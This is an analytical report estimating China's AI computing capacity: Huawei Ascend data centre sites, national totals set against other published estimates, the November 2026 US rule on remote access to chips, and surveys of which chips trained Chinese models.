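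Chip supply provides a rough check on the total. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have about 11% of them. Those chips would fill about 270 CloudMatrix systems, a believable share of the 1,000 or more that Huawei says it has deployed. The 907,000 estimate may be high, because Epoch AI put 910C production at 650,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined. Huawei would therefore have had to sell about 250,000 in the first quarter of 2026, more than half of the 430,000 forecast for the year. If Huawei sold fewer, Horinger's share would be larger but still possible.

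### Growth at Horinger, and two similar sites

Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e and 351 MW in early 2028, when Building 6 opens. It based its estimate for Building 6 on a report that the building can hold 100,000 accelerators and will use Ascend 950s. Epoch AI assumed the 950DT version and again applied 76% occupancy, which gives 76,000 chips.

Building 6 will use more power than Building 5 but add slightly less computing power, because each 950DT counts as only 0.51 H100e under a formula that doesn't include its fast memory. The choice between the 950DT and the 950PR hardly affects the forecast in H100e, because the two chips have the same logic dies.

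Even this growth would not bring Horinger closer to the largest American site, Colossus 2, which should reach 1,824,000 H100e in early 2027. Horinger would have about 8% of that a year later. Epoch AI mentions a report that an unconfirmed second phase could eventually bring the Horinger campus to as many as 50 buildings.

Huawei's other large campus is at Wuhu, in the eastern province of Anhui. Xataka reports that it should reach about 151,000 H100e in December 2027, slightly ahead of Horinger. ServerNews' *Huawei представила четырёхуровневый 3D-ЦОД в качестве эталона для ИИ-кластеров* describes a four-level building there that stacks cooling, computing and power equipment and is designed for clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators. Huawei says it can supply over 90% of the mechanical and electrical systems preassembled.

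ServerNews also cites a construction time of about nine months at Wuhu, compared with the usual 18 to 24. Epoch AI estimates that a building there takes about 18 months (550 days) to become fully operational. Both could be right if the nine months cover only construction and the rest is spent installing and starting up the servers. Prefabricated parts shorten construction, but installation depends on when the chips arrive.

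Horinger is probably not the largest site with Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts a campus elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, run by the data centre company VNET, at 221 MW and 123,000 H100e, rising to 388,000 H100e in late 2027. If all its chips are 910Cs, as Epoch AI estimates, the campus has about 162,000 of them.

The evidence about the chips is weaker at VNET's site than at Horinger. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, so they are very likely Ascends. Epoch AI's suggestion that ByteDance owns and uses the chips at VNET's site is speculative, and ByteDance also buys heavily from Cambricon. The dates for VNET's site are less certain too, because Epoch AI assumed that each building started operating three months after its structure was finished. The two estimates also imply different power needs for the 910C, about 1.4 kilowatts per chip at VNET's site and nearly 1.6 in the 910C-only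 buildings at Horinger. Using the lower figure for Horinger would raise its estimated total to about 95,000 H100e.

### Testing the larger announcements

Companies and news reports usually describe a site by its planned power or chip count, which can be far higher than what is running. The table compares Horinger with three other projects.

| Site | Designed power | Chips installed | Evidence of use |
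|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger | 286 MW of IT power in four buildings | About 113,000 in three buildings | Moving fans at three buildings, vapour at one |
| Z.AI | About 1 GW | At least 10,000 | Part reported to be running |
| Shenzhen | Not stated | Roughly 7,000 to 15,000 910Cs | 92% of capacity booked |
| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | About 1 GW | None reported | Opening expected in late 2027 or early 2028 |

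**Z.AI**, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, develops the GLM family of models. It has been on the US trade blacklist since January 2025, so it cannot legally buy Nvidia's chips. On 21 July 2026 several outlets reported that it had finished a data centre of about 1 GW that uses only Chinese chips. Its shares rose 37% (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*).

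Z.AI had finished the building, but James (2026) reported in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* that the company had switched on only part of it. The clearest figure for installed chips is at least 10,000, which Xataka's *La startup china de IA que lanzó el sorprendente modelo GLM-5.2* attributes to Bloomberg.

Ten thousand 910Cs would need about 15 MW of IT power, 1.5% of a gigawatt. James's headline mentions several clusters of 10,000 chips, and it is not clear that they are all at this site, but five would need only 75 MW. If the gigawatt is all IT power, filling it would take about 670,000 910Cs, more than Huawei made in 2025. If it also covers cooling and other overheads of 40%, the number falls to about 480,000. The full site would provide about 365,000 to 510,000 H100e, less than half of Colossus 2's present capacity.

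TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) describes the chips as "Chinese-made". Xataka notes that Bloomberg did not name the supplier, and considers Huawei the most likely one. If the chips are 910Cs, their memory is foreign and most of their logic probably is too. Other Chinese accelerators with HBM would have a similar problem, because no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in July. Ascend 950PRs, whose memory is probably Chinese, would come much closer to being Chinese-made. Because the model is unknown, the announcement supports only the loosest meaning of "domestic", that Chinese companies designed the accelerators. It does not cover the CPUs, switches and optical parts.

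The best evidence of customer demand comes from a much smaller cluster in Shenzhen. *China Powers Up First 10,000-Chip AI Supercluster*, an article on the minor news site AI Newspaper Today, reports that the cluster uses 910Cs and has a speed of 11,000 petaflops (quadrillion FLOP per second). That would take about 14,600 910Cs if the figure is for FP16, or about 7,300 if it is for 8-bit integers, so the "10,000" is probably a size class rather than a count.

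In FP16 the cluster would provide about 11,000 H100e, 1% of Colossus 2's capacity. Nearly 50 organisations have signed framework agreements for its computing power, bringing bookings to 92%. Bookings don't measure how busy the machines are, but they suggest that customers will accept Ascend chips when they can get them. The cluster is Chinese-designed but contains the same foreign parts as other 910C systems.

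TechNode (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. The Next Web places the site in Ulanqab, with a capacity of about 1 GW, and says it could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. These details come from people familiar with the project, not from DeepSeek.

The order would equal about 82,000 H100e, almost exactly what Horinger has now. At the power per chip that Epoch AI expects for Horinger's Building 6, the chips would use about 285 MW, leaving more than two-thirds of the gigawatt for later purchases. DeepSeek wants the 950DTs to run its models and has no current plans to train on them. H100e understates their value for that purpose, because together they would have nearly twice the memory bandwidth of Horinger's present chips.

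Huawei may struggle to deliver the chips. Outlook Business reports that component shortages are limiting production. At four memory stacks per chip and 80% packaging yield, the order needs about 800,000 good stacks of HBM, while CXMT was only starting limited production in the autumn of 2026. The later opening date helps, because the order equals about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce with Chinese HBM in 2026, but less than a tenth of its forecast for 2028.

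DeepSeek's site is also the most likely to meet a stricter definition of "domestic", because 950DTs with CXMT's memory would count as Chinese-made. If Huawei filled part of the order with smuggled memory, those chips would not count, and satellite images could not distinguish them from the others.

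## China's total AI compute: counting chips and counting demand

China's total AI compute is harder to measure than a single campus's because nobody has located most of the country's AI chips, and many of the chips that Chinese companies use are in other countries. Published estimates of the total range from about 2.8 million H100e for the end of 2025 to 4.6 million for 2026. Chinese-designed chips provide about a third of the total. Colossus 2, at 1.1 million H100e, would equal about a quarter of the higher estimate.

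### Counting chips

In April 2026 ChinaTalk published two estimates that its writers had made separately. Aqib Zakaria's article for ChinaTalk adds up chips by the route through which Chinese companies got them:

| Source of computing power | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
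| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal imports are the best-documented part of China's AI compute, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. Almost half of this legally imported computing power comes from 1.5 million H20s, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia designed for China and sold there until April 2025.

Huawei's 1.25 million Ascends supply about 78% of the total compute from Chinese-designed chips. Nine other companies provide the remaining 204,000 H100e, led by Alibaba's T-Head with 70,500. Zakaria took the Ascend figures from Epoch AI, so they are as uncertain as its production estimates. Most of these chips were designed in China but depend on foreign manufacturing or components.

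Zakaria used Monte Carlo simulations to estimate smuggling in 2025 and rented chips. These simulations draw each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, thousands of times, and record the spread of the results. The method handles uncertainty consistently, but the analyst still has to judge what the ranges should be. Zakaria raised his median smuggling estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of a single alleged plot, in which executives at the server maker Supermicro planned to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. His rental simulation also includes a multiplier for undiscovered arrangements.

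The published range of 1.75 to 4.8 million looks too wide because it adds up the four lower bounds and the four upper bounds. The true total would reach either limit only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, a 90% range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. However, the count covers every chip ever delivered, including any that have since failed.

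### Counting the work

In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino worked from demand, estimating that running trained models for chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and recommendations keeps about 237,000 H100e busy at any moment. He assumed that these chips are busy 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000 H100e for this work.

For training, he started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised the figure by half for suspected under-reporting. He then estimated how many runs of various sizes Chinese organisations carry out in a year. The result was 298 million H100e-hours, which takes about 128,000 H100e if training clusters work four months a year at 80% utilisation. Finally, he divided the sum by 20%, his estimate of the share of the national fleet in operation at any one time:

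(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The last division matters most. Corvino gives 10 to 30% as the plausible range for fleet utilisation:

| Fleet utilisation | National total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million |
| 15% | 3.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 2.2 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million |

He calculates that each percentage point of utilisation changes the total by about 186,000 H100e. This is the average over the whole range, in which the total falls by 3.7 million as utilisation rises by 20 points. The change per point is about 140,000 around his central estimate and about 500,000 between 10% and 11%.

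The formula also appears to count idle time twice. The 55% already accounts for inference chips waiting for work, and the four-month assumption accounts for training clusters sitting idle between runs. Averaged over a year, the training budget keeps only about 34,000 H100e busy, so about 271,000 are in use at any moment. That is under 10% of 2.8 million, at the very bottom of Corvino's own range. Dividing 271,000 by 20% would give a national total of only 1.4 million. His total holds up if the 20% is the share of chips in service at all, and he does mention chips in reserve, in transit or not yet online. But that would mean four out of five Chinese AI chips are out of service.

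Converting tokens into chips is another weak step. Corvino assumes that one H100e processes about 0.8 million tokens an hour. A spokesperson for China's statistics bureau said in July that the country was using several hundred trillion tokens a day, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. At Corvino's rate, even 200 trillion tokens a day would require 10 million H100e, more than anyone thinks China has. His rate is probably much too low for efficient services. In Huawei's own test of DeepSeek-R1, a single Ascend 910C generated about 7 million tokens an hour. At that speed, 200 trillion tokens a day would still require about 900,000 H100e, almost four times his figure for all inference.

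### Is the agreement evidence?

The two totals are almost identical, and Corvino and Zakaria compared them only after finishing. Agreement between independent methods is normally good evidence, but only if the methods could easily have disagreed. Here, however, any utilisation between 12% and 30% would have put Corvino's total inside Zakaria's range. Corvino also warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

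Later data suggest that this is partly what happened. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that Chinese companies could use about 1.2 million H100e of rented chips for frontier models. It also found that data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, had added about 0.7 million between January and October. The difference implies about 0.5 million at the start of the year, which is half of Zakaria's median and just below his 90% range. Using that figure would lower his total to about 2.3 million.

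The count of chips is still the better estimate, because its weak parts are visible and new evidence can correct them one at a time. The demand estimate depends on one utilisation rate, which Corvino took from conversations and common opinion. The safest conclusion for the end of 2025 is 2 to 3 million H100e, with somewhat under 2 million of them inside China.

### Why later estimates are higher

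The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that China has access to about 4.6 million H100e and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The 2027 figure includes 2.8 million H100e of rented capacity. ChinaTalk's April total for all sources is also 2.8 million, but the match is a coincidence.

According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, IFP attributes nearly a quarter of China's supply to remote access and another fifth to smuggling. That allows a rough comparison:

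| | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | IFP, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| Smuggled | 0.5 million | 0.9 million |
| Legal imports and Chinese-designed chips | 1.4 million | 2.7 million |
| Total (H100e) | 2.8 million | 4.6 million |

Much of the difference is timing, because Zakaria's counts mostly stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone should add about 0.9 million H100e in 2026, which would close two-thirds of the gap in the bottom category. To close the rest, the smaller Chinese designers would have to add about 0.4 million that year, twice Zakaria's total for them, so IFP may also have started from a higher base.

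The 2027 forecast is harder to meet. About 65% of the capacity would be US-designed, leaving roughly 3.1 million H100e that must be mostly Chinese. Zakaria's 0.9 million and Huawei's expected 2026 output total 1.8 million, so Chinese companies would have to add another 1.3 million within about a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 1 million H100e in 2028 if it relies on Chinese HBM. So IFP's forecast seems to depend on a good deal of smuggled memory, many more chips with slow memory, or much larger output from Huawei's rivals.

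Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The estimate for China comes from customs records and domestic production data. Ten per cent of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would be about 2 million. That is close to Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China, although he took some of his inputs from Epoch AI.

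Trade records can also reveal smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap suggests that someone misdeclared the goods when they left Malaysia. At an assumed $40,000 per H100e, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 80,000 H100e, an eighth of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled through 2025. The comparison cannot detect chips that neither country recorded.

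Estimates of the American lead vary for similar reasons. Epoch AI's shares imply a lead of about seven to one in chips located in each country since 2022. ServerNews puts the lead at about 16 to one, but only in computing power used for training. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* repeats the 16-to-one figure but applies it to all AI computing power.

### Official totals in EFLOPS

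Chinese officials publish a national total for "intelligent computing power", which covers machines built for AI but not general-purpose servers or scientific supercomputers. They measure it in EFLOPS (exaFLOP per second). The total was 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to a government speech cited in a reader comment under Zakaria's article. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gave a figure of 1,882 in April 2026, as reported in The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). By the end of September the total had reached 2,592, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026).

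News reports usually leave out the number format behind these totals. The format affects how many H100s a total is equivalent to, because the H100's peak speed differs by format. In FP32, a 32-bit format, the H100 reaches about 67 trillion operations per second.

| If the total is in | End of 2025 (H100e) | September 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 million | 39 million |
| FP16 | 1.6 million | 2.6 million |
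| FP8 | 0.8 million | 1.3 million |

The FP32 reading is impossible because it would give China more than the whole world's supply. FP16 fits best, since 1.6 million is close to Zakaria's count of the chips inside China. In FP16, the September figure is also close to IFP's 2.7 million for legal and Chinese-designed chips. The match with IFP would make sense if owners of smuggled chips do not report them, but the ChinaTalk pair is a reason to be wary of close matches.

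The official figures do not form a consistent series either. The September total was 146% higher than a year before, which implies about 1,050 EFLOPS in September 2025. To reach 1,590 by December, China would have had to install about 540,000 H100e in three months, roughly as much as Epoch AI thinks Huawei produced in all of 2025. More likely, the agencies count different things or have widened their coverage. Global Times reports that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur expect 2,576.5 EFLOPS for the whole of 2026, but the official count had already passed that level by September.

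The Star's headline ratio of 6,000 compares the ministry's low-precision figure with the FP64 speeds of China's entries in the TOP500 list. The ratio implies that those entries totalled only about 0.3 exaFLOP per second in April. LineShine joined the list two months later at 2.2 exaFLOP per second, which alone would have cut the ratio to about 750 without changing China's AI computing power.

Even a correct total would not show how concentrated the chips are. 24 Chasa reports that China has 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each. At Zakaria's average of 0.37 H100e per Chinese-designed chip, a 10,000-chip centre would provide 3,700 H100e, or 2% of the 186,000 that a leading training run might need.

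### Why market share is a poor guide

Huawei claimed in February 2026 that its Ascend chips had outsold Nvidia's, according to ServerNews. The claim can only refer to China, since Nvidia's worldwide output is several times larger. Within China it is plausible, because US and Chinese rules had kept out almost everything Nvidia could offer. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese designers to take nearly the whole Chinese market.

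Unit counts don't reflect differences in chip performance. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, using Epoch AI's data, reports that China has received 18% of the world's AI chips since 2022 but less than 10% of the computing power. The average chip sent to China was therefore about half as fast as the average chip sent elsewhere. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half of 2026, which provide about 335,000 H100e if they match Epoch AI's average for this year's Ascends. About 134,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would provide the same computing power.

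Counting chips can also understate Huawei's position. By Zakaria's figures, Chinese buyers had bought 1.5 million H20s and 1.25 million Ascends by the end of 2025, but the Ascends provided three times as much compute, measured in H100e. The H20 does perform better at inference than its H100e rating suggests, because it has fast memory.

Revenue has a different problem. The price rises that Chinese designers made during the memory shortage could increase it without adding any computing power.

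Market share in China counts only chips sold there legally, so it also leaves out smuggled chips and the Nvidia systems that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. Chinese designers could therefore take 90% of domestic sales in 2027 while American chips still supply 65% of the computing power that Chinese companies use.

### Renting abroad, and the November 2026 rule

Three sites in Johor account for about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, according to ChinaTalk. Two belong to DayOne and one to Bridge Data Centres. The 0.7 million H100e added there and at Oracle's site in Batam by October is about twice the computing power of the Ascend chips Huawei shipped in the first half of the year.

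Zakaria doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data between countries. A reader objected that the delay should not matter, which looks right because a training run takes place inside one site and only the data, the instructions and the finished model have to cross the border. By November ChinaTalk agreed. It now estimates that rented chips are about a fifth of China's total but a third of what it can use for the most advanced models, because they sit in larger clusters. If the 1.2 million H100e of rented capacity is a fifth of the total, the national total would be near 6 million, well above IFP's figure. ChinaTalk describes its numbers as illustrative.

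Chinese companies could previously rent access to advanced chips legally. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS reversed course with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China a "significant" amount of computing power. They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the US.

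"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. A leading training run would need about 245 times as many. Splitting a job between buildings does not avoid the limit, because the rule adds up linked sites (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

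Existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and BIS will decide case by case. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) mentions an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for users. This could be a large gap, since DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a single company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes that company to be ByteDance.

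ChinaTalk also reads the rule as not covering data centres in the United States. A lot of compute is available to rent there. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available. Chinese companies could rent at most that much, and they may use little of it.

In ChinaTalk's model, each 10% of China's rented computing power that the rule stops delays the growth of China's frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The six months in the article's title would require stopping somewhat more than half of the rented computing power. Enforcement is uncertain, and the delay to the quality of Chinese AI models could be shorter because ChinaTalk's model measures computing power.

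The rule also affects chips that Chinese companies design but foreign factories make, because it narrows the ways chipmakers and packaging firms can clear such orders without a licence. According to ChinaTalk, the Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had begun pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu. This mainly threatens chips that are designed in China but not made there.

Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that, according to a Reuters source, the restrictions could push Z.AI's GLM-5.5, expected in November, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot, another Beijing developer, said that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas capacity. Hindustan Times reports that Tencent's president expects the company's models to train more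 slowly, and that Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on T-Head's chips. The T-Head chips sold up to 2025 average 0.15 H100e each, so Alibaba would need about 17 of them to replace one rented Blackwell, or fewer if newer designs are faster.

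## Surveys of trained models: how often Huawei Ascend appears

Checking which chips developers used to train their released models is a more direct test of Ascend than counting chips, because companies can use the chips for purposes other than training. ByteDance and Tencent, for example, have said they plan to run finished models on Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

In 2025, Epoch AI surveyed the hardware used to train notable Chinese language models and found that more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. In 2026, researchers at Hugging Face, a website where developers share open AI models, found only one notable developer that had documented training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Training on Ascend was probably rare up to 2024. The evidence for later years is weaker because many developers do not name their chips, and those that don't may differ from those that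 do.

### Epoch AI's 130 Chinese models

Blablová and Rahman studied the 130 Chinese language models in Epoch AI's database that were released between 2017 and 2024. Epoch AI classes a model as notable if it meets at least one of several criteria, such as more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, a training cost above $1 million or the best result on a recognised benchmark. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained over 90% of the 130 models on Western chips, so at most 12 relied entirely on Chinese chips.

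Some of the 130 models came from joint projects with American, Australian or British institutions, which had access to foreign chips. When Blablová and Rahman excluded those projects, they still found that a "clear majority" of the models used Nvidia chips. They gave no percentage for this smaller group, and "clear majority" is a weaker claim than 90%.

Huawei's first training accelerator, the original Ascend 910, came out in 2019, so nobody could have used it for the models of 2017 and 2018. The sample also ends before Huawei made most of its Ascends. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei will have made about 2.75 million from 2024 to 2026, more than 80% of them after the sample ends. For most of the sample period, Ascends were scarce and Nvidia chips were easy to buy. Nvidia held about 90% of the Chinese market before the export controls.

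Blablová and Rahman do not explain how they treated models whose developers never named their chips. If they excluded those models, their 130 could be a minority of the notable Chinese language models. For notable closed models (those the public cannot download), Epoch AI knows the hardware in 38% of cases. At that rate, the full group would have about 340 models, and up to 65% of them could in principle have used Chinese chips. A share that high is not credible for years when Nvidia had almost the whole market, but the same gap in the data would matter much more for 2025 and 2026.

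### Hugging Face's search of 3,876 open models

Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in early May 2026. They believe it is the first systematic audit of training hardware across a large sample of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their program worked in three steps:

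1. It collected each model's description page (its "model card"), plus the research paper and the code repository if they existed.
2. It searched these for signals of a particular chipmaker. "CUDA" or "H100" pointed to Nvidia, and "Ascend", "CANN" or 昇腾, the Chinese name for Ascend, pointed to Huawei.
3. A strong signal such as CUDA could settle the question immediately. For weaker signals, a language model read the text and made a judgement.

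Of the 3,876 models in the final count, 1,581 (41%) showed signals of Nvidia chips. The program found no signals for at least 40%, which leaves at most 19% with signals of another maker, such as Google. Among notable developers, Ríos and colleagues found Ascend in the training documentation of only one, Z.AI, which they call by its former name, Zhipu. They have published their code and data, so anyone can check each model's match.

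The signals are a rough guide to training hardware, because a model's documentation often explains how to run it as well as how its developer trained it. A developer could train a model on Ascends but give instructions for running it with CUDA, and the program might then record Nvidia. A developer could also train on Nvidia chips and advertise that the model runs on Ascend. Several of the strong signals for other makers, such as Intel's OpenVINO toolkit and Qualcomm's Snapdragon phone chips, relate more to running models than to training them. If one in twenty of the Nvidia matches were wrong, about 80 models would be misclassified.

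The search covered Huawei and six other Chinese chipmakers but not Alibaba's T-Head. Alibaba reportedly trains on both Nvidia and T-Head chips, and the program had no way to detect the T-Head chips.

The finding about Z.AI also depends on who counts as a notable developer. Huawei itself has documented training on Ascends, for example in its Pangu team's technical report *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). Ríos and colleagues do not mention Huawei's models, perhaps because few people download them from Hugging Face.

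### How little developers disclose

Epoch AI's larger database has similar gaps. In late November 2026 it listed the type of training hardware for 1,199 of its 3,731 models (32%) and the number of chips for 860 (23%). Some of those entries come from estimates or news reports, so the share of developers who disclose their hardware directly is probably lower.

Epoch AI has matched 85 notable models to Nvidia's A100, 68 to the older V100 and 44 to Google's TPU v3. The documentation for its models database does not give totals by chipmaker, so it has no current number for Ascend. Epoch AI's separate hardware table lists the models trained on each chip, and readers can download it to count the Ascend entries. That count would be a minimum, because two-thirds of the models have no hardware listed.

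*What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, applies a stricter standard. It gives credit for hardware disclosure only if the developer names both the type and the number of chips used for the specific model, so a statement about the chips a company generally uses does not qualify. Meituan, the Chinese delivery company, would not get credit for LongCat-2.0, because it announced a cluster of about 50,000 Chinese accelerators without naming their maker.

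Developers rarely report other details of training either. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) examined 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face and found reported training emissions for 292 of them (6%). American companies also keep some hardware details private. Ríos and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have used chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon without disclosing which chips they used to train which models. A developer's silence about its hardware is therefore weak evidence that it used Chinese chips.

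### What the missing models could hide

If a is the share of models with documented Ascend training and u is the share with unknown hardware, the true share must lie between two limits:

a ≤ Ascend's share ≤ a + u

The lower limit assumes that no silent developer used Ascend, and the upper limit assumes that all of them did. In Hugging Face's sample, u is about 40%. Whatever a is, Ascend's share cannot exceed 59%, because the other 41% of models showed Nvidia signals. This assumes that the Nvidia matches are correct and that none of those models used both kinds of chip.

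Suppose that 1% of the models have documented Ascend training, which is only an illustration. The total then depends on how many of the silent developers also used Ascend:

| Share of silent models trained on Ascend | Ascend's share of all models |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 25% | 11% |
| 50% | 21% |
| All | 41% |

Developers choose whether to disclose which chips they used, and that choice may depend on the chips. Estimates that put Ascend's share at 1 ÷ 60, or 1.7%, may therefore be wrong, because they make the common assumption that developers who don't disclose their chips resemble those who do.

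Developers' locations can narrow the limits on Ascend's share, since few developers outside China are likely to train on Ascends. In a January 2025 snapshot, Epoch AI classed 485 of 2,233 models, or 22%, as Chinese. If the same proportion applied to the Hugging Face models whose training chips are undisclosed, about 340 of them would be Chinese. Those would make up 9% of the whole sample, and Ascend's share of all popular open models could hardly exceed 10%. Among Chinese models alone, though, the training chips would still be unknown for 40%, and the limits would be as wide as before. The Chinese share of popular open models may also have grown since the snapshot.

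For the early years, market shares can help fill in which chips developers used when they didn't say. When Nvidia had 90% of the Chinese market, a developer that named no chips had probably used Nvidia's. That inference no longer works. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that Chinese designers had passed half of their home market while the most advanced training still depended on Nvidia. Companies buy many of these Chinese chips to run models rather than train them, so assuming that half of the Chinese developers that named no chips had trained on Chinese ones would overstate the use of Ascend.

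### Why developers stay silent or speak up

Developers have reasons to hide their use of Ascend. Blablová and Rahman write that US export controls effectively blacklist Chinese AI chips worldwide, so a company that uses Huawei's chips risks American sanctions. The risk is greatest for companies with foreign customers, suppliers or investors.

The clearest Ascend announcements have come from Huawei, Z.AI and iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech-recognition company. These companies had less to lose because they were already on the US trade blacklist and could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips. Others, such as Meituan, have publicised their use of Chinese chips without naming the supplier. That may be a way to get the publicity while limiting the legal risk, although no one has given this as the reason.

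Developers also have reasons to hide their use of Nvidia chips. A company with smuggled chips will not advertise them, and one that rents chips legally abroad may prefer to keep quiet while Beijing urges companies to buy Chinese chips. VTC News' *Chip nội địa phát triển*, a Vietnamese summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post, says that neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot has disclosed its training chips. It also relays a report by The Information that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia hardware, including Blackwell chips.

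Prestige, by contrast, encourages companies to announce Ascend training. In late November 2026 China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, ran a three-day livestream of the monitoring screens for a training run on more than 8,000 Ascends, according to Global Times' *China’s full-stack AI ecosystem matures as more models are being trained*. Few companies would do that for a cluster of Nvidia chips. Successful Ascend runs are therefore more likely to be publicized than failed ones or ordinary Nvidia runs.

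Ríos and colleagues report that some hardware information exists only in Chinese-language announcements, which their program did not search. They give the example of DeepSeek, which many reports link to Ascend training, though its model cards and technical reports do not mention such training. Epoch AI's staff also find it harder to discover models through Chinese documents and websites, but they think they miss few of the largest ones.

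### Which models get counted, and how

Selecting models by notability gives a different set from selecting them by popularity, and both methods can miss small or specialised models. Silicon UK's *Hong Kong Research Group Trains AI Model With Huawei Chips* describes a medical model that helps surgeons plan operations and find similar cases. CAIR, a Hong Kong research centre, trained it on Ascend 910Bs and announced it in December 2024. The centre had signed an agreement with Huawei in 2023 because it wanted an alternative as US restrictions tightened. A model for a few hospitals is unlikely to get a million users or 5,000 citations, or to be among the 4,000 most downloaded.

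Hugging Face's sample also leaves out closed models, which include most of iFLYTEK's Spark series. Epoch AI includes closed models in its database and aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Chinese models with documented Ascend training are often in this slower group.

The two surveys also treat related models differently. When a model family has several versions, Epoch AI prefers the one that took the most computing power to train. In Hugging Face's list, each popular version is a separate entry, so one family trained on Nvidia chips can add many to Nvidia's total.

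A team can also retrain a model that someone else built. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* reports that a group including Huawei ran post-training for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. A survey could record the result as a new model trained on Ascend, as another version of DeepSeek's model or not at all. *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) points out that "training" can mean pre-training, fine-tuning or several other stages with very different hardware needs. A statement that a company used Ascends "in training" may refer to only a small part of the work.

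Adapting an existing open model to Ascend also takes much less labour than starting a new one. An engineer in Beijing estimated that training an open model such as DeepSeek's on Ascends would take two or three people a month longer than on an Nvidia system, VTC News reports. A new design such as Kimi K3 could take about ten engineers more than six months. That is at least 20 times as much labour, so derivative models are likely to reach Ascend first.

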